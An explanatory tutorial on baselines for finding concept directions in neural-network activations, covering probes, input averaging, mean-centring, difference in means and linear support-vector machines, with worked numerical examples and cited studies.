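# Baselines for concept directions: input averaging and linear support-vector machines

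## Concept directions, probes and baselines

A concept direction is a vector proposed to represent a human-understandable concept inside a neural network, such as a city being in France or a photograph containing stripes. Finding such vectors is a large part of interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs. Methods range from a few lines of arithmetic to elaborate training procedures, and researchers who propose an elaborate method usually justify it by showing that it outperforms a simple one, called a baseline. Two common baselines are input averaging and linear support-vector machines (SVMs). Input averaging uses the mean of the network's internal values over examples that share the concept as the direction. A linear SVM looks for the flat boundary that separates examples with the concept from examples without it by the widest margin, and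 the direction is perpendicular to that boundary.

### What it means for a concept to be a direction

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. The model's design fixes the length of this list, d, which is 1,600 in GPT-2 XL and over 4,000 in the smallest Llama 2. The d numbers are also the coordinates of a point in d-dimensional space, so activations have distances and angles between them, and we can talk about directions in that space.

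A competent model completes the prompt "Paris is located in the country of" with "France". In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2024) looked for the concept "located in country: France" in the activation of "Paris". When a name had several tokens, they used the last one ("lin", if the model splits "Berlin" into "Ber" and "lin"), because earlier work had found that the middle layers add facts about a subject to its final token. In Llama2-7B, they read the activation at layer 17, well before the model produces a word.

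If the concept is a direction, then some fixed vector v exists such that the activations of Paris, Lyon and Marseille reach further along v than those of Berlin or Tokyo. The dot product measures how far. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

v · a = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + v_d a_d

Suppose activations had only three entries and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), a vector of length 1. If the activation of "Paris" were (3, 4, 1), its score would be 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. If the activation of "Berlin" were (4, −2, 5), its score would be 2.4 − 1.6 = 0.8. Berlin's activation is longer, but its score is lower because little of that length lies along v. A rule such as "French if the score is above 3" would then use the direction to detect French cities. Choosing among many countries doesn't require a threshold. Chanin and colleagues computed one direction per country, scaled each to length 1,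 and predicted the country with the largest dot product.

A concept direction is not guaranteed to exist. The idea that one often does is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to word vectors from 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" roughly equalled "man" minus "woman". The strong version holds that networks represent every feature they use as a direction. It has known counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, has plenty of support but is so loose that hardly any result could refute it. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one model, one layer, one concept and one dataset. On that view, "the France direction" is shorthand for a direction at layer 17 of Llama2-7B that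 works on a particular list of cities.

### Probes and concept activation vectors

Researchers usually get a candidate for v by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from activations whether the concept is present. A linear probe computes w · a + b, where training sets the weights w and the offset b, and w is the proposed direction. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, dates the first studies of this kind to 2015. The word "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares probes to thermometers because they measure each layer without changing the network. In its tests on ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error in predicting the image's class fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block measured.

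Those probes predicted the classes that the network had learned to output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, extended the idea to any concept for which a user can collect examples. To get a direction for "striped", they collected pictures of striped things and random pictures, then trained a linear classifier to tell apart the network's activations on the two sets. They kept the classifier's weight vector, which is at right angles to its boundary, and called it a concept activation vector, or CAV. Their method made a linear classifier's weights a standard concept direction. To test whether the direction mattered to the network's output, they computed for each photograph of a zebra whether a tiny step along the "striped" vector would raise the network's score for "zebra", and reported the share of photographs for which it would.

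Kim and colleagues warn in the same paper that even a randomly chosen set of pictures yields a CAV, because the classifier will return some boundary whatever examples it gets. They therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5.

Linear classifiers are still in common use. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) describes them, usually in the form of logistic regression or linear SVMs, as arguably the most widely used supervised way to obtain a CAV. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which compares classifiers for Google's Gemini models, includes linear probes among its baselines.

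### Detection and steering

A direction can be used to detect whether a concept is present, or to steer the model by adding the direction to its activations to change what it does.

The simplest score for detection is accuracy, the share of test examples that the detector gets right. In the Paris example, it is the share of cities not used to build the directions for which the correct country scores highest. Accuracy can make a detector look better than it is when the concept is rare. If one city in twenty is French, a detector that always answers "not French" is right 95% of the time. Many studies therefore report AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. An AUROC of 0.9 means that if we pair a random French city with a random non-French one, the French city scores higher 90% of the time. Chance is 0.5, and a detector that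 always answers "not French" would also get 0.5.

Chanin and colleagues scored steering by editing activations and checking the output. At every layer, they subtracted the France direction from the activation of "Paris" and added the Germany direction, with each direction scaled to 7.5% of the activation's length in Llama2-7B. The edit succeeded if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France". They called the success rate causality. The test is fairly lenient, since some third word could still be the most likely continuation.

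*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering 500 concepts for each model and layer tested, sets a harder test of steering. The steered model answers ordinary instructions, and a second language model gives each answer separate grades of 0, 1 or 2 for whether the concept appears, whether the answer still addresses the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero, so a model that repeats "France" endlessly scores zero.

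A method that detects a concept well may not steer well, and vice versa. In *AxBench*, the linear probe reached an average AUROC of 0.940 but an average steering score of only 0.098 out of 2. One reason to expect such gaps is mathematical. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a probe's weights and a steering vector are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as d numbers. If a network were rewritten so that the first entry of every activation doubled, with later layers adjusted to leave all outputs unchanged, a steering vector's first entry would have to double to keep its effect, while a probe's first weight would have to halve to keep its score. Anyone who steers with a probe's weights is therefore assuming, usually without saying so, that the network's existing scale is the right one.

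### Why 81% means little on its own

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained ordinary linear probes for 148 object concepts, such as "horse" and "car", on the activations of ResNet-50. The probes averaged 81% accuracy on test sets where half the pictures contained the object, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers then collected pictures without a horse that the horse probe had wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe with those pictures labelled as horses. The second probe's training data contained no horses. Across the 148 concepts, probes trained this way averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the actual object.

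So a classifier trained without any examples of the concept achieved 24 of the 31 percentage points above guessing. Much of what the probes detect seems to be scenery. For example, the "car" probe responded to road and vegetation. The comparison is a little unfair to the original probes, because they were trained on real horses and cars and then used to select the pictures for the other classifiers, so some information about the concept may have leaked through. Even so, it is hard to treat 81% accuracy as evidence that the direction represents "horse".

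Belinkov illustrates the general problem by asking whether an imaginary probe's score of 87.8 is high or low. The answer depends on what the score is compared with, and there are three kinds of comparison.

Comparing a method with a simpler one given the same data shows whether the added complexity improves the results. Chanin and colleagues report 81% for their own method on Llama2-7B, against 73% for a linear SVM and 70% for input averaging. Their task required choosing among many possible answers, so this 81% is not directly comparable to the 81% for horses.

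A control is a run with the information of interest deliberately removed, for instance by shuffling the labels or drawing the direction at random. Its score shows how well the procedure does without that information, which can be surprisingly well. Alain and Bengio found that on handwritten digits, the layers of an untrained network cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%.

An upper bound, which Belinkov calls a skyline, shows how much room is left for improvement. It can be human performance, the best published result, or the performance of a dedicated model trained for the task directly from the text.

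Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, report an unusually full set of such numbers for a probe that uses activations from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to sort descriptions of situations into ten emotions.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Nearest class mean, same layer as the best probe | 52.1% |
| Probe on the token embeddings, before the first layer | 54.5% |
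| Classifier on weighted word counts, no activations | 54.6% |
| Linear probe at layer 11 | 63.6% |

The probe scores nearly 54 points above guessing and 9 points above a classifier that uses only word counts. For the pair "afraid" and "terrified", the probe does no better than the word-count classifier (60.3% against 61.4%). The word-count classifier is both a simpler method and a control, because it removes the language model from the experiment. The table gives no upper bound. People might also struggle to tell "afraid" from "terrified" in a one-line description, in which case 63.6% could be close to the best anyone can do with these labels.

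Low scores can also mislead. *Excess Separability* (2026), which summarises the debate over probes, calls a negative result weak evidence that a property is absent, since it shows only that a linear probe could not read the property at the place tested. Lee and colleagues cite a network trained on the board game Othello, where linear probes for "black piece" against "white piece" were only 62–75% accurate. When the researchers changed the labels to "my piece" and "your piece", accuracy rose to 99%.

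Some scores also depend on unreported choices. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to show whether a model detects that it is being tested. Each direction is a difference in means, the average activation on prompts that announce a test minus the average on prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël wrote 36 versions of the framing around identical tasks and scored each on four models of different sizes from one family. Depending on the framing, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. That range includes the opposite trends that two earlier groups had published.

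### Five things "special" can mean

Researchers who present a concept direction usually want to claim that it is special. They may mean any of five things, and each needs its own comparison.

1. It detects the concept better than chance. The comparison is with random directions or shuffled labels. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) includes one of these: random directions stayed near an AUROC of 0.5 at every layer of six models, while the trained ones reached 0.7 or more.

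2. It carries more than the text shows. French place names have a look to them, and a classifier with access to nothing but spelling could get some way on "Saint-" and "-sur-". The test is to train such a classifier and see how far it gets. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this with runs of three to five characters.

3. A simpler method would not have found it. Here the rivals are input averaging, the linear SVM and their relatives, working from the same examples at the same layer.

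4. The model uses it. Lee and colleagues separate the formation of a representation, which a probe can test, from its use in producing the output, which calls for an intervention. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers erased a property from the activations and found that a high probe score did not necessarily go with a large loss in the model's performance.

5. No other direction does the same job. A successful edit with one vector leaves this open, and somebody has to go looking for other vectors that work as well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that for steering there are infinitely many, at least for edits small enough that the model's response is close to linear.

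## Averaging activations

Input averaging asks less of the researcher than almost any other way of finding a concept direction. It needs examples of the concept, but no counterexamples and no training. Chanin and colleagues used it as their simplest baseline. For the concept "located in country: France", it takes five steps:

1. Collect prompts about French cities, such as "Lyon is located in the country of".
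2. Choose a layer and a token position, here a middle layer and the last token of the city's name.
3. Average the activations at that place, entry by entry.
4. Scale the average to length 1.
5. Score a new city against every country's direction by dot product, and pick the highest.

In symbols, if the n examples have activations a⁽¹⁾ to a⁽ⁿ⁾, the average m and the direction u are

m = (a⁽¹⁾ + a⁽²⁾ + … + a⁽ⁿ⁾) / n

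u = m / ‖m‖

where ‖m‖ is the length of m. Step 4 stops a country from winning merely because its average is long. The method adds no constant to any score, so it has no way to correct for a country whose scores all run high.

Step 2 takes the most judgement. Some researchers use the activation at the last token of the prompt, while others average over every token of a story or every patch of an image, depending on where they expect the model to represent the concept.

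### The common offset

When averaging works, it is because the differences between examples cancel. Paris is a capital and Marseille is a port, but averaging the activations for enough French cities should remove such differences and leave what represents being French. But the average also keeps whatever is common to all activations, including those unrelated to France.

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write the activation of each example as a sum of three parts:

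a⁽ⁱ⁾ = αᵢ f + b + r⁽ⁱ⁾

Here f is the direction we want, αᵢ is how strongly example i expresses the concept, b is an offset common to all activations, and r⁽ⁱ⁾ is the rest of example i's activation. If the r⁽ⁱ⁾ terms have mean zero, they average out over many examples, and the average activation approaches αf + b, where α is the average of the αᵢ. Adding examples doesn't remove b, because it is the same in every activation.

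The offset from zero is large. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) computes an average activation for each token in the vocabulary, then finds the centre of these averages. In GPT-2, the centre's distance from zero grows from 35 to 379 across the layers. The distance from the centre to a typical token's average is only about 0.8 times the centre's distance from zero in the early and middle layers, and 0.3 times at the last layer. In the deeper layers of Gemma-2, this ratio is 0.6 to 0.7.

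Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, compare activations to the stars of a distant galaxy, which may be light years apart but all lie in nearly the same direction from Earth. The usual measure of how closely two vectors align is their cosine, the dot product after scaling both to length 1. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, found that random pairs of text activations from the middle layers of UniAR, a model that generates both text and images, had an average cosine of 0.75.

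A three-dimensional example shows how this spoils detection. Suppose class A has the average (10, 1, 0) and class B has the average (10, 0, 3). The 10 is the common offset, and the classes differ only in the other two entries. The cosine between the averages is 0.95. Scaled to length 1, the averages are about (0.995, 0.100, 0) and (0.958, 0, 0.287). A weak example of B, with activation (10, 0, 1), scores 9.95 for A and 9.87 for B, so the method classifies it as A. The third entry, the only one that marks the example as a B, adds 0.29 to B's score. But B's average is longer than A's, so scaling shrinks its first entry more, which gives A a lead of 0.37 from the offset alone.

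The remedy is to subtract the midpoint of the two averages, (10, 0.5, 1.5), from each of them before scaling. This removes the 10 they share and leaves (0, 0.5, −1.5) and (0, −0.5, 1.5), which point in opposite directions.

| Directions | Test example | Score for A | Score for B | Read as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averages | (10, 0, 1) | 9.95 | 9.87 | A |
| Centred averages | (10, 0, 1) | −0.95 | 0.95 | B |
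| Centred averages | (0, −0.5, −0.5), also centred | 0.32 | −0.32 | A |

In the last row, we subtract the midpoint from the test example too, and the method gets it wrong again because this example is closer to A's average than to B's (1.4 against 2). Centring the averages corrects the direction, but the cut-off along that direction must be chosen separately. In this example, leaving the test activation uncentred happens to put the cut-off where the example is classified correctly. The choice of cut-off doesn't affect steering or the AUROC of a single direction, because neither uses one.

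### What to subtract

The variants of input averaging differ in what they subtract and therefore in the data they need.

| Method | Direction before scaling | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Input averaging | mean(concept) | Examples of the concept |
| Mean-centring | mean(concept) − mean(broad set) | Examples of the concept and a broad, unlabelled sample of inputs |
| Difference in means | mean(with) − mean(without) | Examples with the concept and examples without it |
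| Mean of paired differences | mean(a⁺ − a⁻), over all pairs | Matched pairs, one input with the concept (a⁺) and one without (a⁻) |

All three subtractions remove the common offset, at least roughly, since b appears in both terms. They are also close relatives. Suppose a share p of the broad set has the concept and the rest resembles the examples without it. Then

mean(concept) − mean(broad set) = (1 − p) × (mean(with) − mean(without))

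so mean-centring gives the same direction as the difference in means, only shorter. In the three-number example, p is one half. In practice the directions differ, because a broad sample of web text doesn't look like a hand-picked set of negatives.

The choice of negatives also affects what the direction represents. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, allows negatives that are either opposite to the concept or unrelated to it. "Happy" minus "sad" and "happy" minus "a recipe for soup" are both differences in means, but they need not be the same vector.

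The mean of paired differences equals the difference in means on the same examples, so the benefit of pairing comes from the choice of examples. Zeng and colleagues used 100 pairs per concept, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and took activations at the last token. Whatever the two sentences share cancels within each pair, which removes much more than the offset. The best-known version of this method is contrastive activation addition, which *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes as the mean of paired differences at one layer and the last token. An earlier method, activation addition, used a single pair.

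Brzozowski and Chung grouped activations from a small language model, Pythia-160m, into clusters and found that the mean cosine between the cluster averages fell from 0.362 to 0.002 after centring. This drop is a fair measure of how much the offset had inflated the cosines, but it isn't evidence that the centred averages are good concept directions. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) gives a short proof that if we centre K vectors on their own mean and they end up equally long, their average cosine is exactly −1/(K − 1), whatever the vectors were. This is −1 for two classes, as in the example above, and almost 0 for a large number, so a large set of random vectors would also have a mean cosine near 0 after centring.

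*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a model's activations for 169 demographic groups, defined by combinations such as age and party, with survey data. Centring the activations by subtracting their shared average raised the overall correlation from 0.185 to 0.301, but the correlation fell within each of the three types of group tested, for example from 0.455 to 0.375 for age and party. Centring had put the different types on a common scale without making the differences the study was about any clearer.

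### Mean-centring in 2023

Jorgensen and colleagues introduced mean-centring as a way to steer language models. Earlier methods often needed an opposite to subtract, such as "hate" for "love", but many concepts, such as fantasy stories, have no obvious opposite. They collected 200 short fantasy stories written by GPT-3.5, averaged the activations over all tokens, and subtracted the average for 200 texts of the kind GPT-2 was trained on. They did the same for science fiction and sports.

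For each direction at layer 29 of GPT-2 XL, the researchers found the tokens in the model's output vocabulary with the largest dot products. Without centring, the top five were the same for all three genres: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". With centring, the top tokens for fantasy included "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", while those for sports included "victorious" and "triumph". In GPT-2 Small, adding a centred direction produced stories with more words from the target genre and fewer from the original one than the unsteered model's stories.

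In a second experiment, GPT-2 Small continued the first halves of toxic comments. The researchers built a direction from 500 short "loving" paragraphs, with and without centring, and compared both versions with activation addition based on the pair "Love" and "Hate". Two classifiers rated the continuations, and the centred direction scored best on both positive sentiment and low toxicity. Neither classifier measured coherence. One published continuation reads "I LOVE ME SO I LOVE LOVE", though GPT-2 Small is not very coherent without steering either.

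The clearest numbers come from the third experiment, where the concept is a task, such as naming a country's capital. The researchers averaged GPT-J's activations on prompts that contained worked examples of the task, then added the average to a bare prompt such as "England:" and checked whether the model answered "London". Across six tasks, steering at layer 15 gave the right answer 45.7% of the time with centring and 29.2% without. Most of the gain came from two tasks, capitals and English-to-French translation. The other four, which included antonyms and plurals, improved only a little.

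Centring did not help at every layer of GPT-J. Differences in the offset between layers did not predict the gains, although the researchers guessed that centring would help most where the offset was strongest. They also found a much weaker offset in the two Llama-2 models than in GPT-J. The three-part equation explains why a plain average can go wrong, but it does not yet predict how much centring will help in a given model and layer.

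### Averaging in 2026

Researchers now normally subtract a baseline from the average activation, and newer work mostly tries to get better examples. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built difference-in-means directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts related to AI safety, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, a person supplied a description of one or two sentences. A language model then invented a situation and wrote two stories from it, one for each side, with the same characters and setting. The researchers used five languages, ten genres, ten situations and two story-writing models to produce 1,000 stories per side, or about two million in all, for roughly $500. They ran the stories through six models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, skipped the first 50 tokens of each story, averaged the activations over the rest, and subtracted one side's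 mean from the other's.

The number of stories an average needs depends on its purpose. With 8 stories per side, the direction separated new stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model, but two directions built from different sets of 8 stories had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories, the AUROC was at least 0.985 and the cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. Directions built from two halves of the full set had a cosine above 0.99. A good detection score on a small sample is therefore poor evidence that the direction is stable. If a new method's direction is compared with an average of eight examples, the result depends on which eight were used.

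The directions also worked outside the stories they came from. When the researchers built them from one model's stories and tested them on the other's, the median AUROC was at least 0.993. They then searched 128,000 real chat exchanges and 128,000 passages of web text for the places where each direction scored highest, and had another language model check the top candidates. Each of the 1,036 pairs had at least one confirmed example in each model family. Because this test covered only the top candidates, it doesn't show how many instances the directions missed. In steering tests, where the prompts already concerned the concept's theme, the best setting for each model averaged 1.18 to 1.27 out of 2 on a score adapted from *AxBench*.

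Scherbakov and colleagues argue that it is better to subtract a named opposite than the mean of a mixed set. If we subtract the average of many emotions from "calm", and most of those emotions are unpleasant, the result is largely a direction for pleasantness. It also changes whenever somebody edits the list of emotions. The argument is convincing for emotions. However, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, found that subtracting the mean of all the concepts' averages steered better than an ordinary difference in means in all three models they tested on *AxBench*. This result is compatible with the argument for opposites, because their ordinary difference in means used concept-free texts as the baseline, and they had no matched opposites to compare. A mixed set may well work better than a neutral one but worse than a good opposite.

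For simple nouns, researchers often skip the large collection of examples. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) introduced a method that prompts the model with "Tell me about {word}", takes the activation just before the reply begins, and subtracts the mean activation for other words. Its experiments applied this method to 50 words. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) extends it to 500 concepts, with 100 unrelated nouns as the baseline. The average cosine similarity between the resulting vectors is 0.032, but the standard deviation is 0.281, so plenty of pairs still overlap.

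Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, adapted the recipe to test whether Gemma 3 represents the word "Jupiter" and a picture of Jupiter in similar ways. They took activations at the word's tokens, because in early layers the information has not yet moved to later tokens, and subtracted the mean for 100 baseline words such as "gondola" and "knowledge". For pictures, they subtracted the average activation of a plain grey image. Without these subtractions, the offset would have dominated the comparison. They then adjusted the pixels of a grey image until its centred activation lined up with the word's. When GPT-5 was told the category and asked what the images showed, it recognised more than half of the animals made from layer 1. These recipes average only the baseline and use a single activation for the concept, so any quirk of that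 one word or prompt stays in the direction.

### What an average ignores and what it absorbs

Averaging discards information about how much the examples vary. Suppose two entries of the activation are each 1 higher on average for French cities than for other cities, but within each group the first varies by about 0.1 and the second by about 10. The first entry is then almost enough to tell whether a city is French and the second is nearly useless, but the difference in means gives them equal weight. Correcting for this requires the within-class covariance, which describes how activations vary among examples with the same label.

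The other weakness is that the direction includes anything else the positive examples share that the comparison set lacks. This is more serious because more data doesn't fix it. Averaging removes only what differs between the positive examples, and subtraction removes only what they share with the comparison set. In the three-part equation, the r parts no longer scatter around zero.

Xenos and colleagues deliberately introduced this kind of flaw into training data for ten *AxBench* concepts. They built one training set with a natural mix of topics and another of the same size in which about 90% of the examples came from a single topic. On the lopsided set, the steering score of the centred averages fell from 0.565 to 0.306 out of 2, and their cosine with the topic's direction reached 0.849. Removing the topic component by hand raised the score to 0.583, so the topic seems to account for the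 whole loss. Their own method, which suppresses the directions along which other concepts' examples vary, scored 0.543 on the lopsided set without using topic labels.

Prompt format can do the same. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) built vectors for relations such as "antonym" from open-ended English prompts, open-ended prompts in another language, and multiple-choice questions. They averaged the outputs of selected attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, whereas the methods above average whole activations. For the same relation, the open-ended and multiple-choice vectors were nearly at right angles. When Llama 3.1 70B was prompted for a counterpart to "salty", the English antonym vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The French one favoured the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the multiple-choice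 one raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The researchers subtracted no baseline, so an offset specific to each format may explain part of the difference. Vectors built from a different set of heads favoured "sweet" in all three formats.

The averaged examples can also share a label. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers a model that must say whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. To find a direction for sound reasoning, a researcher might subtract the mean activation on the model's failures from the mean on its successes. If nearly all the failures are contradictions, the result is roughly "follows" minus "contradicts", and adding it just pushes the model towards answering "follows".

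The remedies mostly involve comparing examples that share a background or format. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) sorts examples into clusters with a similar background and subtracts each cluster's own mean instead of one overall mean. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) studies directions for whether a model is being tested. Test prompts tend to be rigid multiple-choice questions, while everyday prompts are chatty, so the paper uses four sets of prompts, with tests and ordinary requests each in both formats. With such data, one can take the difference between tests and ordinary requests within each format, then average the two differences to cancel the effect of format.

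This works only for the confounds that somebody thought to balance. The paired stories of Scherbakov and colleagues share a plot and a cast but still differ in vocabulary. The researchers found that the more similar the words on the two sides of a pair, the more stories it took for the direction to stabilize. Word frequencies alone, without any model activations, distinguished the 52 slowest pairs from the 52 fastest with an AUROC of at least 0.97.

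## Training a linear support-vector machine

A linear SVM is trained to separate examples with the concept from examples without it, so it needs both kinds. Averaging produces a direction without testing whether it separates the examples used to compute it.

### The widest margin

Each training example has a label y, which is +1 if the city is French and −1 if it isn't. Like other linear probes, the SVM scores an activation a as w · a + b, where b is the intercept, and a positive score means "French". The boundary is the set of points that score zero, and an activation's distance from it is the absolute value of its score divided by ‖w‖, the length of w.

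If one flat boundary separates the groups, many slightly tilted ones usually do too, and as Cortes and Vapnik pointed out in *Support-Vector Networks* (1995), not all of them will work well on new examples. An SVM uses the boundary with the widest margin, the gap between the nearest examples on either side. Multiplying w and b by the same number leaves the boundary where it is, so we can fix the scale by requiring the nearest examples to score exactly +1 and −1. The margin is then 2/‖w‖ wide, and the widest margin belongs to the shortest w:

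minimise ‖w‖² subject to y⁽ⁱ⁾ (w · a⁽ⁱ⁾ + b) ≥ 1 for every example i

The examples that score exactly +1 or −1 are the support vectors. The solution is a weighted sum of their activations, w = Σ αᵢ y⁽ⁱ⁾ a⁽ⁱ⁾, where αᵢ is zero for all other examples. Removing a city far from the boundary, or moving its activation further away, therefore doesn't change w, whereas an average weights every city equally.

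In the earlier three-number example, the averages were (10, 1, 0) for class A and (10, 0, 3) for class B. Training on just these two points gives w = (0, 0.2, −0.6) and b = 0.8, so A scores 1 and B scores −1. The common offset of 10 gets a weight of zero because it doesn't help distinguish the classes.

### Violations and the constant C

Real groups often overlap, and then no boundary meets every condition. Cortes and Vapnik's answer was the soft margin, which allows violations at a cost. The usual measure of a violation is the hinge loss:

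loss = max(0, 1 − y (w · a + b))

A French city that scores 2.5 costs nothing. One that scores 0.4 is on the correct side but inside the margin, and costs 0.6. One that scores −1 costs 2. Training then minimises

½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the losses)

The constant C sets the penalty for margin violations. A larger C produces a narrower margin with fewer violations. Some software applies the constant to the ‖w‖ term instead, so a larger value produces a wider margin with more violations.

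C also changes the direction. Suppose each activation has two entries, with two French cities both at (0, 0) and two foreign cities at (−1, 0) and (−1, −4).

| French cities at (0, 0) | C | w | Direction (length 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 10 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Two | 0.1 | (0.2, 0.4) | (0.45, 0.89) |
| One | 10 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| One | 0.1 | (0.1, 0) | (1, 0) |

With C at 10, only the nearer foreign city affects the direction. With C at 0.1 and two French cities, the margin is so wide that all four examples fall inside it and contribute equally to w. The direction turns by 63 degrees and, in this example, becomes the difference in means. Both directions rank the French cities above the foreign ones, but with C at 0.1 the nearer foreign city falls on the French side of the boundary.

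The last row shows the effect of class imbalance. The α values in each class must have the same sum, and no single α can exceed C. With only one French city, the α values of the foreign cities can therefore add up to at most C, and the nearer foreign city gets all of it. If we double C for the French city alone, a common correction for imbalance, the direction returns to (0.45, 0.89).

The effect of C depends on the scale of the activations, so the same value can have different effects in different studies. If every activation becomes 10 times longer, w can shrink to a tenth of its length without changing any score, so the same C has the effect of one 100 times larger. In many language models activations grow from layer to layer, so using the same C for every layer means weaker regularization in later layers.

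### From two classes to many, and what researchers keep

An SVM separates two classes, so choosing among 20 countries usually means training 20 SVMs, each with one country's cities as positives and all the other cities as negatives. This is called one-against-the-rest training. A new city gets a score from each SVM and is assigned to the country with the highest score. If the countries have equally many cities, each SVM is trained on 19 negatives for every positive, so the method itself causes the imbalance in the table.

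The concept direction is w scaled to length 1. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025), a paper on computing concept activation vectors faster, describes this as the established method. It discards the intercept and the length of w, which determines the margin's width.

Discarding an SVM's weight length and intercept doesn't affect the AUROC for one concept, but either omission can change the result when choosing among countries. Suppose the France and Spain SVMs both have weights of length 0.5, with intercepts of −4 and −2. If a city's dot products with the France and Spain unit directions are 10 and 9, comparing the directions alone classifies it as French. The full scores are 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 for France and 0.5 × 9 − 2 = 2.5 for Spain, so the SVMs classify it as Spanish. Accuracy computed from the directions can therefore differ from the SVMs' accuracy.

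### When the intercept is missing

Some implementations leave out the intercept, which forces the boundary through the origin. The SVM can still recover a threshold by putting some weight on the common offset, since an entry that is the same for every input adds the same number to every score.

In the example with (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 3), the best weights without an intercept are about (0.08, 0.21, −0.60). The first entry adds 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 to both scores, as the intercept did before. That entry of w encodes the threshold, not a difference between A and B.

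A large offset is less harmful than a small one because a tiny weight on it is enough. If the common entry is 1 instead of 10, the best weights become (0.42, 0.58, −0.47).

| Training | w | Cosine with the direction found using an intercept |
|---|---|---|
| With an intercept, either offset | (0, 0.20, −0.60) | 1 |
| No intercept, offset 10 | (0.08, 0.21, −0.60) | 0.99 |
| No intercept, offset 1 | (0.42, 0.58, −0.47) | 0.74 |

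In the last row, the relative sizes of the second and third entries have also changed, so the damage extends beyond the entry that serves as the threshold. Steering with this vector also pushes the activation along the offset.

A common workaround is to append a constant 1 to every activation and let its weight act as the intercept. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) note in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that this doesn't give the standard SVM. The quantity to minimise becomes ‖w‖² + b², which penalises a boundary far from the origin. This is the same situation as in the last row of the table, with the appended 1 in place of the offset. It is safer to fit an unpenalised intercept or, when the classes are balanced, to subtract the midpoint of the two class means before training.

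### Why perfect training accuracy says little

Activations have thousands of entries, while a concept dataset may have only a hundred examples. Some boundary will then separate the training examples whatever their labels are. A boundary does this if its weights give each example its own label as a score, w · a⁽ⁱ⁾ = y⁽ⁱ⁾. For 100 examples in 4,096 dimensions, that is 100 equations with 4,096 unknowns, which have a solution for any choice of labels provided that no activation is a weighted sum of the others.

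Thomas Cover, an information theorist, published the general count in 1965. Take n points in d dimensions, with no special alignments among them (any d or fewer of them are linearly independent). The number of ways to label them that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

2 × Σ (n − 1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1

Here "m choose k" is the number of ways to pick k things out of m, and it is zero when k is larger than m. An intercept counts as one extra dimension. For the four corners of a square, with an intercept, n = 4 and d = 3, so the count is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The other two, which no line can separate, give diagonally opposite corners the same label and neighbouring corners different ones.

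For n = 100 and d = 4,096, the sum includes every possible k and equals 2⁹⁹. Doubling it gives 2¹⁰⁰, the total number of ways to label 100 examples, so a boundary exists for every labelling, including labels assigned at random. The share of separable labellings falls to one half only at n = 2d, which is 8,192 examples here.

So a training accuracy of 100% on 100 cities is no evidence that the activations represent "French". Only accuracy on held-out examples can provide that evidence, and it can be much lower. The object probes of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues all separated their training pictures perfectly but averaged 81% on new ones. Choosing C also requires held-out examples, which should be different from those used for the final score.

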